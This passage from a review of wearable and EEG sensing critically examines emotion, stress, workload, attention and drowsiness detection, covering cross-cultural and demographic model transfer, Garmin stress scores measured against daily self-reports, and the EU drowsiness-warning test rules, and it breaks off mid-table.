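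This is some of the best evidence that bodily patterns of emotion carry over between distant cultures, although it comes from posed faces. Moving the face takes effort and can change breathing, so the patterns may be similar partly because people made the same movements. Researchers also disagree about whether emotions have distinct bodily patterns at all, and the finding needs to be replicated with emotions that arise in ordinary life.

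Many other cross-cultural studies test whether people can recognise other people's emotions, rather than what they feel themselves. Cosme, Tavares and colleagues (2021), in *Cultural differences in vocal emotion recognition*, tested 33 people from Guinea-Bissau and 32 from Portugal. All spoke Portuguese and were students or recent graduates in biomedical subjects. They listened to Portuguese people acting out emotions with sounds such as laughs and screams, and chose the emotion they heard.

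The Portuguese listeners were more accurate by 1.82 standard deviations. The size of listeners' skin responses did not differ significantly between the groups (d = 0.24, p = 0.066). Cosme and colleagues describe the skin results as preliminary, partly because they had fewer usable recordings than for the listening test. The skin responses may also reflect the effort of the task more than any emotion the listeners felt. The study therefore can't show that Portuguese and Guinea-Bissauan people have the same bodily response when they are afraid.

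If a developer hires Portuguese observers to label emotions in recordings from Guinea-Bissau, the observers may make many more mistakes than they would with Portuguese recordings. A sensor model trained on those labels could then be inaccurate for people in Guinea-Bissau, even if their sensor readings were perfect.

The SEED family of EEG datasets has Chinese, French and German versions, which lets researchers compare cultures. In a 2022 study, Wei Liu, Bao-Liang Lu and colleagues trained emotion models on one nationality and tested them on another. Models performed better when trained and tested within the same culture. The French and German patterns were more like each other than like the Chinese one. Models trained on Chinese data transferred poorly to the other groups, although models trained on those groups worked well on the Chinese recordings.

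These differences may not be due to culture alone. The French and German groups had only eight people each, compared with 15 in the Chinese group. According to *EEG based Emotion Recognition* (2022), SEED's creators showed Chinese participants only Chinese films because cultural background affects how strongly a film works on people. This is a good way to induce emotions, but testing a model in another country then changes both the people and the films. Accuracy can fall sharply on new films even within one country.

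A separate film test for each nationality would help, but many papers that use all three datasets don't attempt transfer. *Differentiable Logic Gate Networks for Low-Latency EEG Classification on Edge Devices* (2026), for example, trains a model on some of a person's film clips and tests it on others from the same person. High accuracy in all three countries would show that the method can be retrained in each one, but not that a model built in Shanghai would work in Paris.

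The largest of these cross-cultural studies, *Generalization and Personalization of Mobile Sensing-Based Mood Inference Models* (2022), used phones instead of body sensors. It collected nearly 330,000 mood reports from 678 students in eight countries, from Denmark to Mongolia. The phone data that best predicted mood differed between countries, and models trained only on European data did best for European students, though by small margins. These differences make sense for behaviour, since an evening at home may relate to mood differently in Copenhagen than in Asunción. It is less clear how far they apply to heart rate or sweat.

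### Tests between men and women and between ages

Singh and colleagues also used FEEL, their collection of wearable datasets, to test whether models transfer between men and women and between "young" (18 to 25) and "old" (over 25) people. The old group could consist largely of people in their late twenties. The table gives the best F1 achieved with any choice of signals.

| Trained on | Tested on | Arousal | Valence |
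|---|---|---:|---:|
| Women | Men | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Men | Men | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Men | Women | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Women | Women | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 18–25 | Over 25 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Over 25 | Over 25 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Over 25 | 18–25 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 18–25 | 18–25 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

Models trained on women predicted men's valence better than models trained on men did. Singh and colleagues conclude that valence transfers well between groups, while arousal depends more on the individual. A simpler explanation is that the within-group and between-group scores aren't comparable, because the researchers tried fewer models within groups than between them, as in FEEL's other transfer tests.

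A random forest trained on women's pulse data scored 0.71 for valence in men, while the best model trained on men's pulse data scored only 0.52. The choice of models can't fully explain this gap, so something about the procedure or the measure must also have differed.

The transfer scores also look weak next to those of a program that always gives the same answer. If F1 again refers to the negative class, always answering "negative valence" would score about 0.72 across the datasets in the sex comparison and 0.74 in the age comparison, and none of the transferred models beat that. For arousal, always answering "high" would score about 0.60 and 0.61 in the same comparisons, higher than any model in the table.

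Even good F1 scores in both groups wouldn't establish measurement invariance. A model could have the same F1 for men and women while wrongly flagging more women and missing more men. Reporting false alarms and misses separately for each group would reveal this. FEEL also rescales each person's readings, which removes many differences in baseline, so its results don't show how a device that applies one cutoff to raw readings would perform.

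The choice of label may affect how well scores transfer between age groups. Fournier, Azzakhnini and colleagues (2026), in *Appraisal Dimensions Generalise Better than Emotion Labels for Cross-Age Affect Recognition*, recorded 52 young adults doing memory and attention exercises with a virtual assistant controlled by a hidden person. They compared these recordings with earlier ones of older adults, some with mild cognitive impairment. Observers rated emotions, such as frustration, and appraisals, such as whether the person seemed able to cope.

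When the researchers trained models on one age group and tested them on the other, predictions of emotion labels fell to about chance, while predictions of appraisals stayed above it. But appraisals had been easier to predict from the start. On the young adults, models trained on the same age group reached an average agreement of 0.37 with the appraisal ratings and 0.25 with the emotion labels, where 1 is perfect. The statistical analysis found strong evidence against any difference in how much the two declined.

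Training on both age groups together gave about the same accuracy as training only on the age group being tested, so a developer could offer one model instead of two. The models used speech, video and text but no bodily signals, so a model that uses wristband data would need to be tested separately.

### Who is missing from the datasets

Three of the most common EEG datasets, SEED, DEAP and DREAMER, contain data from only 70 people in total. According to *A Brain Wave Encodes a Thousand Tokens* (2025), SEED's 15 participants had an average age of 23.3, DEAP's were aged 19 to 37, and DREAMER's were 22 to 33. A model can therefore do well on all three without being tested on anyone of retirement age. Reports of DEAP's sex ratio also differ. *A Brain Wave Encodes a Thousand Tokens* lists 17 men and 15 women, while *HADUA* (2026) lists 16 of each.

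Wearable datasets have similar gaps. WESAD includes only three women, and its researchers excluded people with mental disorders, chronic illness or cardiovascular disease. MAUS has two women among its 22 participants. FEEL's dataset on alcohol use disorder covers a less typical group, but only 11 people, ten of them women. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't account for culture or health.

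Adding a few people from each missing group would make a dataset more varied, but not large enough to test whether a model works for those groups. WESAD, for example, includes three women. A stress detector that failed completely for 63% of women would still have about a 5% chance of working on all three. Testing it on older women, or on women with dark skin who take beta-blockers, would require recruiting many people from each of those groups.

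## How wearable stress scores compare with what people report in daily life

Researchers can check a watch's stress score by asking wearers how stressed they feel, usually through short phone surveys several times a day. These self-reports have the weaknesses described earlier, but they are collected in daily life, where people use the watch and no laboratory task determines when stress begins.

In *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025) compared wearable stress scores with what students at Dutch universities and colleges reported in daily life. The study was part of a project to build an early warning system for depression.

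### Three months of scores and answers

The students wore a Garmin Vivosmart 4 for 85 days and answered four phone surveys a day. In each survey, they rated the statement "I feel stressed right now" from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). The watch calculated a stress score from 0 to 100 every three minutes, using heart rate, HRV and movement. For the main analysis, which included 730 students, the researchers averaged the scores from 15 minutes before each survey to 15 minutes after it.

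Because students differ in their resting pulse and in how they use a rating scale, Siepe and colleagues focused on whether a student's score was higher than usual when that student felt more stressed than usual. Slightly simplified, their model was:

watch score = student's usual score + time-of-day effect + slope × (current report − student's average report) + error

The slope is how many points the watch score rises for each extra point of reported stress. Each student has their own slope, and the model estimates the average and how much the slopes vary.

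On average, the wearable's stress score rose by 0.49 points (95% interval 0.35 to 0.63) for each one-point increase in reported stress. If a student who usually answers 2 answers 5 one evening, the model predicts a score only about 1.5 points higher than on a typical evening. Moving from the bottom of the self-report scale to the top adds about 3 points. By comparison, scores were about 23 points higher at the evening survey than at the morning one.

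The standardised association was 0.026, so when a student's reported stress rose by one standard deviation, their watch score rose by 0.026 standard deviations. This was distinguishable from zero because there were so many observations, but it is far too weak to infer a student's feelings from the score. The link was also weak without adjusting for time of day. In that analysis, the fixed effects, the parts of the model that apply to all students, explained about 0.1% of the variance in the watch score.

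The slopes also differed a lot between students, with a standard deviation of 1.29. The model assumes that they follow a bell curve, so the share below zero depends on how far zero is from the average:

0.49 / 1.29 = 0.38 standard deviations

The model implies that about a third of students tended to get lower stress scores when they felt more stressed, because about 35% of a bell curve lies more than 0.38 standard deviations below its average. That share depends on the bell-curve assumption, and many of the negative slopes would be close to zero. About one student in 40 would have a slope above 3, enough to raise the score by 18 points across the whole scale. The score might be useful to these students, but identifying them would take many survey answers.

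The researchers did the same analysis for tiredness and sleep. For tiredness, they used Garmin's "body battery", a score from 0 to 100 that is meant to show how much energy the body has left. The last column below shows the result of the same bell-curve calculation for each measure.

| What students rated | Watch measure | Students | Change per extra point | Standardised association | Slope in the unexpected direction |
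|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stress now | Stress score | 730 | +0.49 points | 0.026 | 35% |
| Tiredness now | Body battery | 781 | −1.55 points | −0.082 | 17% |
| Sleep quality last night | Sleep duration | 709 | +20 minutes | 0.26 | 6% |

The association for sleep was ten times as strong as the one for stress, even though sleeping well and sleeping for a long time aren't the same. Students may have seen some of the watch's figures, since the researchers turned away applicants who would find its calorie estimates stressful. Checking their sleep duration before rating their sleep could have strengthened that association. Seeing the stress score could have influenced their stress ratings in the same way, which makes the weak association for stress more surprising.

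### Could the measurements be at fault?

The surveys and the watch may have measured different moments. The body may react before a person notices the stress, or someone asked about "right now" may think back over the past few hours. Siepe and colleagues tested this by averaging the watch scores over 15, 30, 60, 120 or 240 minutes before, around or after each survey, which gave 15 ways to match the data. The average slope ranged from 0.17 to 0.67. Even at the highest slope, the watch score rises only about 4 points between "not at all" and "very much".

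These 15 versions vary the timing and length of the window. They all use the same question, watch and group of students, so they can't rule out problems with any of those.

The single question is a weakness, since students may mean different things by "stressed". The average answer was only 2.4 out of 7, so students had little room to report feeling less stressed than usual. But their answers still varied, typically by about 1.2 points around each student's own average.

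Random error in both measures is unlikely to have reduced a true correlation of 0.5 to the observed 0.026. If the standardised association is treated as a correlation, the attenuation formula given earlier implies that each measure would need a reliability of about 0.05, meaning that about 95% of its variation was error. But the stress score followed a clear daily pattern, which pure noise would not. The association between tiredness and body battery was also three times as strong, even though tiredness was a single question in the same survey and body battery came from the same watch's heart and movement data. Random error could still hide a weak relationship. If both measures had a reliability of 0.3, for instance, the true correlation would be about 0.09.

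Systematic problems with the score are harder to rule out. Firstbeat Technologies, which developed the algorithm, has not published enough detail for others to reproduce it. When Siepe and colleagues plotted a million scores, they found unusually many at exactly 25, the highest value that Garmin counts as "no stress". They speculate that this may keep people from being told too often that they are stressed. If the algorithm assigns 25 to many different readings, it discards differences that might have matched how students felt.

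Missing data could also have affected the results. The typical student had no stress score for 42% of surveys and left 33% unanswered. The researchers also excluded students with valid data for less than a quarter of the surveys, and 730 of the original 1,193 students remained in the stress analysis. The watch doesn't calculate stress during physical activity, so it would miss a student's stress while running to an exam. Students may also ignore their phones when they are most stressed. If physiological and reported stress would have matched most closely at these moments, the study underestimates the association. Using 15 time windows can't recover the missing readings or answers.

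The study also excluded people with moderate to severe symptoms of several mental-health problems, including depression, and people in treatment for them. Among the students who took part, the association between reported stress and the score was no stronger or weaker for those with more depressive symptoms at the start. This result may not apply to people with serious symptoms, since most of them were excluded.

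Finally, the study used only one, fairly old watch model. Newer hardware may record the pulse more accurately, but poor hardware doesn't easily explain why the associations were so much stronger for sleep than for stress. The two groups who took part in summer also showed weaker associations for stress than the first winter group, but stronger ones for tiredness and sleep. If the watch had simply worked badly in summer, all three associations should have been weaker.

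Researchers have since started using newer wearables. For example, *Identifying Burnout in Pediatric Clinicians Using Wearable Biometric Data* (2026) uses daily stress levels from a Garmin Venu 3 as one of its inputs. Such an input could help identify burnout without matching how stressed the wearer feels at a given moment.

### Stressed or excited

If the stress score mainly measures bodily arousal, it should also rise when people are enjoying themselves. Van der Mee, Koyuncu and Lemmers-Jansen (2025), in *Are you stressed or just excited?*, tested this with 95 healthy students in the Netherlands, 80 of them women. The students wore a Garmin device for 28 days and reported their mood five times a day.

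Scores were linked to positive moods of high or moderate intensity. They tended to be lower when students felt more calm or relaxed, with a trend towards higher scores when they felt more enthusiastic. The researchers found no association with negative moods, including intense ones, and concluded that the name "Stress Score" is incorrect and misleading.

The finding about positive moods is stronger evidence against calling this a stress score than the lack of a link with negative moods. Healthy students may seldom feel intensely angry or anxious, so the study could have missed a modest association. But if the score rises with pleasant excitement, a high score can't by itself show that something is wrong. The results for calm and relaxed moods suggest that the score contains some information about how people feel, though it may be better at showing that someone isn't relaxed than at showing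 why.

### Stress in the laboratory

The same model of watch appears to perform better in a laboratory. In *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements*, Rosenbach, Itzkovitch and colleagues (2025) had 60 people do restful and mentally stressful tasks while wearing a Vivosmart 4 and a Polar H10 chest strap. They preregistered the main study after a pilot with 29 people.

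Garmin's stress score differed significantly between stress and rest, and it correlated with heart rate and two measures of heart rate variability (HRV). But it was only marginally useful for predicting how stressed people said they felt. Heart rate had the strongest association with those reports.

This result raises doubts about what Garmin's algorithm adds. The score combines several signals, but here it was a worse guide to how stressed people felt than pulse, one of the simplest of those signals. Pulse alone might not be a better guide in daily life, where many things besides mental tasks raise it.

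The Garmin score can differ, on average, between rest and a stressful task without showing which ordinary moments felt stressful. The laboratory result supports the average difference, while Siepe and colleagues tested whether the score matches how stressed people felt in daily life. One research group could therefore call the score validated and another could call it misleading.

### WHOOP's studies of its own users

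In a much larger study, *Wearable derived cardiovascular responses to stressors in free-living conditions*, Presby, Jasinski and Capodilupo (2023) analysed 8,928 periods of "high-stress work" from 1,778 users of the WHOOP fitness wristband. All three worked for the company that sells it. They used readings only from times when the wearer was still and adjusted them for each person's usual pattern at that time of day.

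Heart rate was higher during stressful work than in the half hour before it, and stayed higher for up to 30 minutes afterwards. HRV tended to be lower during the work, but the drop wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.06). The drop became significant only from 90 minutes after the work ended. This is a problem for products that use HRV to detect stress as it happens, although the delayed drop could reflect a slow recovery.

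Physical effort may explain part of the rise in heart rate. When the researchers included moments of movement, heart rate averaged 114 beats a minute during the work periods, almost as high as the 116 during light runs in the same study. Presby and colleagues acknowledge that the stress may have been psychological, physical or both. Users entered activities by hand or WHOOP's software detected them automatically, but the researchers do not report how many work periods came from each source. If the software used heart rate to detect some of them, a raised heart rate during those periods would be expected.

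The paper concludes that wearables can "quantify stressful events". Wearable measurements changed on average during periods already marked as stressful, but detecting stress also depends on how often similar changes occur during enjoyable or uneventful activities. The paper did not test WHOOP's own stress score.

*Inter- and Intrapersonal Associations Between Physiology and Mental Health* (Presby, 2025), a later company study, used monthly questionnaires from more than 170,000 users. Between people, the largest standardised association was 0.09, between perceived stress over the past month and resting heart rate during sleep. The study also examined changes within the same person in about 3,200 frequent responders. The largest association there was 0.04 in absolute size, between depression and physical activity, so the within-person associations with stress were no stronger than that.

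These figures are about long-term stress, so they can't be compared directly with those for students' momentary stress. They do show that a very large dataset can reveal real relationships that are too weak to be much use to an individual. WHOOP presumably had an interest in finding stronger relationships.

### More favourable results

Some studies have found a closer match. *Assessing Minority Stress and Physiological Response Through Ecological Momentary Assessment and Sensors*, the protocol for a small study described below, summarises several of them. In one, peaks in a smartwatch's stress measure corresponded with the stress physicians reported while working on electronic health records. In another, which used a chest strap, lower HRV predicted higher reported stress, and reported stress predicted a fall in HRV within ten minutes. A third found a significant but weak association. Better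 sensors and a shorter gap between sensor readings and self-reports may therefore improve the match, at least at the group level.

The small study gave more encouraging results in June 2026. In *Real-Time Stress Experiences and Physiological and Psychological Responses Among LGBTQ+ Young Adults*, Jun, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 people in San Diego wear the same Garmin model for 14 days and answer four surveys a day about stress. The researchers averaged the Garmin stress scores over the hour before each survey.

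Most of the questions went only to the last 14 participants. Among them, wearable stress scores were 5.9 points higher when someone reported any kind of stress (95% interval 1.5 to 10.3) and 8.2 points higher after an LGBTQ+-related microaggression, such as hearing someone use the wrong pronoun (1.0 to 15.3). But scores were not significantly associated with how stressed people felt at the moment of the survey. Each step up the original five-point scale for that question went with a rise of 1.2 points (p = 0.27), or about 5 points from "not at all" to "extremely". This estimate is larger than the 3 points in Siepe and colleagues' study but much less certain.

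Jun and colleagues didn't adjust for time of day. In the Dutch study, scores were much higher later in the day than at the first survey. If people in San Diego also reported fewer stressful events in the morning, when they had just got up, time of day could explain some of the difference.

The study's 14 participants reported stress in 53% of the surveys that had a matching watch score, but in only 32% of those without one. If the watch mostly missed stressful moments, the surveys without a score should have shown more stress. The sample is too small to tell whether this pattern holds in other groups, but it shows that researchers can't assume which way missing readings bias a result.

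Earlier research is similarly mixed. Jun and colleagues cite a review by Vaessen and colleagues of 36 daily-life studies, in which 35% of 135 analyses found a significant link between reported stress and heart or blood-pressure measures in the expected direction. If there were no link, only about 2.5% would find one by chance, although the 35% may be inflated if researchers are more likely to publish positive results. Another review, by Weber and colleagues, found that only about half of 104 studies reported positive associations between everyday stress and bodily responses. There is probably a relationship, but studies don't find it consistently.

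Relatively few studies of stress detectors look for stress in daily life. *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools* (Sathyanarayana, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that covered college-aged students. Ninety-seven used standard stress tests or tasks, while only 11 trained their models on answers to survey messages. About half of the 134 relied on the WESAD dataset, which has 15 participants.

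### Bodily stress and felt stress

Someone could accept these numbers and still defend the watch by arguing that its score measures stress in the body and shouldn't be expected to match a feeling. TechRadar's *I'm a smartwatch expert* makes this argument against headlines that called smartwatches useless. Its writer asked WHOOP's AI coach what the app's stress metric meant, and the coach replied that the metric was "based on signals from your body, not how you feel emotionally".

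There is good reason to treat bodily strain and reported stress separately. Siepe and colleagues cite laboratory research in which people's reported stress sometimes had little to do with their bodily responses. They also describe a study of the Vivosmart 4 in which heart rate and stress scores rose after vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects. If the score is meant to show bodily strain, it may have been accurate for those people even though they felt fine.

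Siepe and colleagues call this difference in meaning a "semantic gap" and emphasize that their findings don't make the score useless. A measure that is nearly unrelated to self-reports could still add information when predicting something else, such as depression. But it would have to improve the prediction, and a weak correlation with self-reports is no evidence that it does, because most noise would also correlate weakly with them.

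A score defined as bodily stress therefore needs different evidence. Agreement with a chest strap would support the claim that it tracks heart activity, and Rosenbach and colleagues provide some evidence of that. To claim that high scores indicate harmful strain, a company would need to show that they predict poorer health or slower recovery. If "physiological stress" just means whatever the algorithm produces, no result could show that the score was wrong.

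It also becomes harder to promote the score as a more objective version of what people report. In Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you’re stressed?*, Eiko Fried, one of the researchers in the Dutch study, questions whether "objective" is the right word for wearable data and points out that the data contain errors and gaps.

### What "stress" means on a screen

Most people probably take the word "stress" on a watch to mean worry or pressure. Garmin's *Stress Tracking* page explains that the score reflects "physiological states", but it also describes a chart that turns orange above 25 and blue below it, and calls this contrast "the key to identifying stressed and relaxed states". Some Garmin devices can alert the wearer to an unusually high score and suggest a breathing exercise.

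Suppose a violinist loves performing but spends her Sundays worrying about money. Her watch might show high stress during concerts and low stress while she worries at home. Both readings could accurately reflect the state of her body, but if she used them to work out what was making her unhappy, she might mistakenly give up performing.

In VU Amsterdam's *Smartwatches' Stress Monitors Fail to Distinguish Between Excitement and Stress* (2023), Denise van der Mee warns that when a watch shows that they are stressed, many people believe it and may start to worry or feel worse. Van der Mee suggests replacing "stress" with a more neutral term, but adds that Dutch doesn't have one yet. In English, "bodily arousal" would fit the evidence better.

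It isn't clear how often the name "stress score" does harm. *Sleep, Health Care–Seeking Behaviors, and Perceptions*, a Canadian survey of people who use wearables to track their sleep, found that about 44% thought the device had a positive effect on their stress, about 4% thought it had a negative effect, and roughly half noticed no effect. The survey asked about wearables in general rather than stress scores, and people who found their device upsetting may already have stopped wearing it.

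A company that wants to keep using the word "stress" in its everyday sense could test whether its score rises when wearers report distress, and whether it rises less when they are happily excited. Based on the data from the Dutch students, Garmin's score on the Vivosmart 4 would probably fail both tests.

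## Mental workload, attention and drowsiness

When a watch's stress score differs from what its wearer reports, there is usually no third measure to show which is right. Emotion research has the same problem. Of the 19 datasets that Singh and colleagues compared, 18 took their labels from the stimulus or from self-reports. Cognitive states look easier to check, because researchers can make a task harder and count the mistakes, time how quickly a student responds, or film a driver's eyelids closing. These checks are more useful when they measure the state itself rather than something that often accompanies it.

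### Checking a workload score

Researchers often vary workload in the laboratory with the n-back task, the memory exercise used in the MAUS dataset. Participants judge whether each letter matches the one shown n letters earlier. In the sequence T, K, T, the last letter is a match in the 2-back version but not in the 1-back version. Participants must hold more letters in mind when n is higher, while the display and the way of responding stay the same.

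After a task, people often fill in the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. A common version averages the six ratings. Researchers can also use errors and reaction times to measure workload.

*REVELIO* (Oppelt, Foltyn and colleagues, 2025) combined recordings of 83 people who did an n-back task and either used a driving simulator or played two video games. Among the 37 people in the gaming group, NASA-TLX ratings, errors and response times all increased with each step up in n-back difficulty.

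Task labels and participants' ratings of workload don't always agree. *When Context Dominates* (2026) studied how ready people are to take over the driving of a car. Participants rated mental demand, effort and frustration lower when they had an n-back task than when they had no extra task, perhaps because the task relieved boredom. A model would therefore learn to classify the n-back condition as high workload if trained on the task labels, but as low workload if trained on the ratings.

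Task performance can also be a misleading measure of workload. *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking* (2026) found that performance did not uniformly worsen as workload rose. People can keep up by trying harder until they run out of capacity. Two air traffic controllers might therefore make equally few mistakes even if one finds the work easy and the other is close to their limit.

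### Signals of mental effort

When people work hard on a memory task, theta waves in the EEG (about 4 to 8 cycles a second) usually strengthen over the front of the head, while alpha waves weaken. *An Evaluation of the EEG alpha-to-theta and theta-to-alpha band Ratios* (2022) tests ratios of the two as workload measures. But theta also strengthens as people become drowsy, so it could be hard to tell concentration from drowsiness using a headband with a single forehead electrode.

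The pupil widens with mental effort, usually by less than half a millimetre, while a change in lighting can alter its diameter by several millimetres. Heart rate variability (HRV) tends to fall with effort, but talking and standing up also change it.

Oppelt and colleagues trained the same kind of neural network on one signal at a time to tell high from low task load in people who were not in its training data. The table shows the AUROC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen high-load recording above a randomly chosen low-load one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

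| Signal | n-back | Driving simulator | Video games |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pupil size | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Heart (ECG) | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Skin conductance | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Eye movement | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Facial movement | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.56 |

Pupil size was the best signal for the n-back memory task and the games but one of the worst for driving, where facial and eye-movement data did best. A sensor chosen for its results on the n-back task could easily be the wrong one for a car. Combining heart, skin, muscle, breathing, eye and facial data gave 0.87 across all tasks.

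Facial movement gave 0.76 overall, but on the n-back task it gave 0.85 for people from the driving study and only 0.54, barely better than guessing, for people from the gaming study. Both groups did the same kind of memory task, so the network had probably learned something about the faces that was specific to the people or the set-up of the driving study.

### New people and new tasks

*ProtoGIB-Workload* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an EEG model on the last 10% of each person's data after training it on the earlier part, and separately on people left out of training. The table shows the F1 score averaged over the classes.

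| People | Conditions | Same person | New person |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 48 volunteers | Rest or multitasking | 96% | 80% |
| 36 volunteers | Rest or mental arithmetic | 87% | 73% |
| 8 air traffic controllers | Five levels, from rest to an emergency | 82% | 26% |

Accuracy on new controllers was 29%, compared with 20% for guessing among five equally common levels. The twelve other models that Zhang and colleagues tried had even lower F1 scores. Each training run used data from only seven controllers, so it is unclear how much a larger dataset would help. This dataset is the closest to a real job, and the one where a wrong score would matter most.

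New tasks can be even harder for models. Oppelt and colleagues left out one task at a time, trained on the others, and tested on the omitted task, always using people who were not in the training data.

| Task tested | Trained on the same task | Trained only on other tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| n-back | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| *Overcooked! 2* (a cooking game) | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| *Hogwarts Legacy* (an adventure game) | 0.88 | 0.79 |
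| Driving simulator | 0.88 | 0.41 |

An AUROC of 0.41 is worse than guessing, so the model tended to rate the low-load recordings from the driving study above the high-load ones. It was also confident in its ratings, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.07 to 0.45. A car using this model could not have detected the problem from the score alone.

The smaller losses for the games offer limited reassurance because, when testing on one game, Oppelt and colleagues had still trained on recordings of other people from the gaming study, made with the same set-up. When they left out that whole study and trained only on the driving study, the AUROC fell to 0.52 for the cooking game and 0.58 for the adventure game. A product would have to work with new people, a new set-up and often a new task at the same time.

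### Learning the task instead of the workload

In both the driving simulator and *Hogwarts Legacy*, every low-load recording came from a rest period. A model could therefore score well by detecting steering or button presses, without any information about mental effort. Oppelt and colleagues acknowledge this. The two larger datasets in Zhang and colleagues' study also compare a task with rest.

Light and speech can provide similar shortcuts. If the hard level of a game takes place in a dark cave and the easy one in a sunny field, the player's pupils will be wider on the hard level even if it takes no more thought. An air traffic controller handling an emergency probably talks more than one at rest, and talking changes breathing and adds muscle activity to the EEG.

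*Workload-Aware Systems and Interfaces for Cognitive Augmentation* (2020) describes how movement can distort an EEG measure of workload during an assembly task. Planning a hand movement weakens brain waves of 8 to 12 Hz, which overlap with alpha, so reaching for a part can look like mental effort. The work defends its results partly on the grounds that the same measure had responded to an n-back task. That response shows the measure can detect memory load, but movement during assembly could still affect it.

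A better design changes the difficulty but keeps the movements much the same. In *Continuous Mental Effort Evaluation during 3D Object Manipulation Tasks* (2015), a model trained on n-back data estimated workload while people manipulated virtual objects. Its estimates were higher when the researchers inverted the controls than in the next task, when the controls worked normally again. A workload measure should show this difference. But the model used muscle signals as well as EEG, so the higher estimates may partly reflect people tensing up as they struggled with the inverted controls.

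Oppelt and colleagues compared their model's scores on the n-back task with people's NASA-TLX workload ratings. The two were correlated (0.45 in the gaming group), but the relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for the task's difficulty level. The model could distinguish a hard task from an easy one, but there was no sign that it could distinguish people who found the same task harder from those who found it easier. A workload sensor is mainly useful if it can detect these differences between people, because whoever sets the task already knows how difficult it is.

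### Attention in classrooms

In 2019, a *Wall Street Journal* video showed pupils at a primary school in Jinhua, China, wearing EEG headbands made by a company called BrainCo. A light on the forehead turned red when the device classified a child as concentrating and blue when it classified them as distracted. Teachers and parents received scores. Local officials stopped the trial after public criticism.

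To justify a blue light, the company would need to show that the child is missing the lesson when it comes on. In the nearest published research, from 2017, Li-Wei Ko and colleagues recorded EEG from 18 university students during ordinary lectures and asked them to respond as fast as possible to targets that appeared occasionally. Slower responses tended to follow stronger slow waves, including theta, at the back of the head. Reaction time is a check independent of the EEG, but it tests something narrower than whether a student is following the lesson. A student absorbed in the lecture might be slow to notice a target, and a bored one might be watching for it.

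In a 2019 study, Stephen Hutt, Sidney D'Mello and colleagues tested eye tracking more directly by putting inexpensive eye trackers in classrooms where 135 high-school students were learning biology from a computer tutor. They trained models to predict when students reported that their minds had wandered. For students left out of training, the F1 score for mind wandering was 0.59, compared with 0.24 by chance. When the team ran the system live with 39 new students, the score fell to 0.40, which they attributed to how the live system handled missing data.

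Gaze carries some information about mind wandering, at least when everyone is looking at a screen. An F1 of 0.40 means many false alarms, many missed episodes, or both. That error rate could be acceptable for a gentle prompt to reread a paragraph, but not for a report to a child's parents. The labels were also self-reports, and students may not notice that their minds have wandered until someone asks. Attention therefore loses most of the advantage that cognitive states were supposed to have over emotions.

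An alternative is to test what students learned. Schools care about learning, but a test score can't show whether a student was paying attention in a particular minute, and a student who already knows the material can daydream and still get full marks.

Car safety tests avoid much of this difficulty by measuring where the driver looks. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) has testers record the driver's gaze location and the car's warnings during track tests. Another instrument can verify that a driver is looking away from the road, but it is harder to verify that a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about it.

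### Drowsiness at the wheel

The usual eyelid measure of drowsiness is PERCLOS, the percentage of time that the eyes are mostly closed, commonly defined as at least 80% covered. If a driver's eyes are that far closed for 9 seconds of a minute, PERCLOS is 15%. Long, slow closures raise PERCLOS much more than ordinary blinks do. Sunglasses and glare can hide the eyes from a camera, and a driver looking down at the speedometer can seem to have closed them.

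Cars can also monitor steering and lane position for signs of drowsiness. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) lists two: the driver makes fewer tiny steering corrections and more large, fast ones, and the car's position in its lane varies more. These signs are hard to detect in city driving, which requires a lot of steering, so the rules apply mainly to faster roads. On EEG, drowsiness typically appears as bursts of alpha waves while the eyes are still open, followed by slower theta waves.

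Researchers usually compare these measures with the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS), on which people rate themselves from 1 ("Extremely alert") to 9. At level 7, a person is sleepy but needs no effort to stay awake. Level 8 means staying awake takes some effort, and level 9 means the person is fighting sleep.

Much of this research uses simulators, because letting people fall asleep on a motorway is dangerous. In 2013, David Hallvig and colleagues compared simulated and real driving by having ten people drive a real road and a simulated copy of it, by day and by night. People were sleepier in the simulator, both by their own ratings and by their EEG and eye recordings. At night, they weaved more in the simulator, but they slowed down and moved to the left in the lane only on the real road. A detector trained on simulated weaving could therefore miss signs of drowsiness on real roads.

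Heart signals have predicted drowsiness poorly in real-road tests. Anna Persson, Christer Ahlström and colleagues used recordings of 86 drivers, both rested and short of sleep, to predict KSS ratings from HRV alone. Accuracy was 85% with two classes and 64% with three. It dropped to 44% when they tested on drivers left out of training, and the model did worst on the sleepiest class. The 44% probably refers to three classes, where guessing would give about 33%. These figures don't apply to eyelid cameras or steering systems, which use different signals.

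### A legal pass mark for drowsiness warnings

Regulation 2021/1341 is unusual in setting a pass mark for drowsiness detection. It requires new types of car, van, bus and lorry that can exceed 70 km/h to have a drowsiness warning system that works without biometric information such as facial recognition. The manufacturer must show that the system detects drowsiness at level 8 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS), though the system may warn the driver at level 7.

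The test needs at least ten participants who had no part in developing the system and who resemble the vehicle's intended drivers. They can drive in a simulator or on a real road with a safety backup. Once they begin to feel sleepy, they rate themselves on the KSS roughly every five minutes. The regulation recommends muting the warnings, since a beep could wake a participant up before the next rating.

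A warning counts as correct if the rating before or after it is at least 7. A miss requires a rating of at least 8, so a driver whose highest rating is 7 can add a correct warning but never a miss. An 8 may not count as a miss either, depending on the next rating. The table shows the outcomes when the system gives no warning.

| Three ratings in a row | How the test counts them |
|---|---|
| 7, 8, 8 | A miss |
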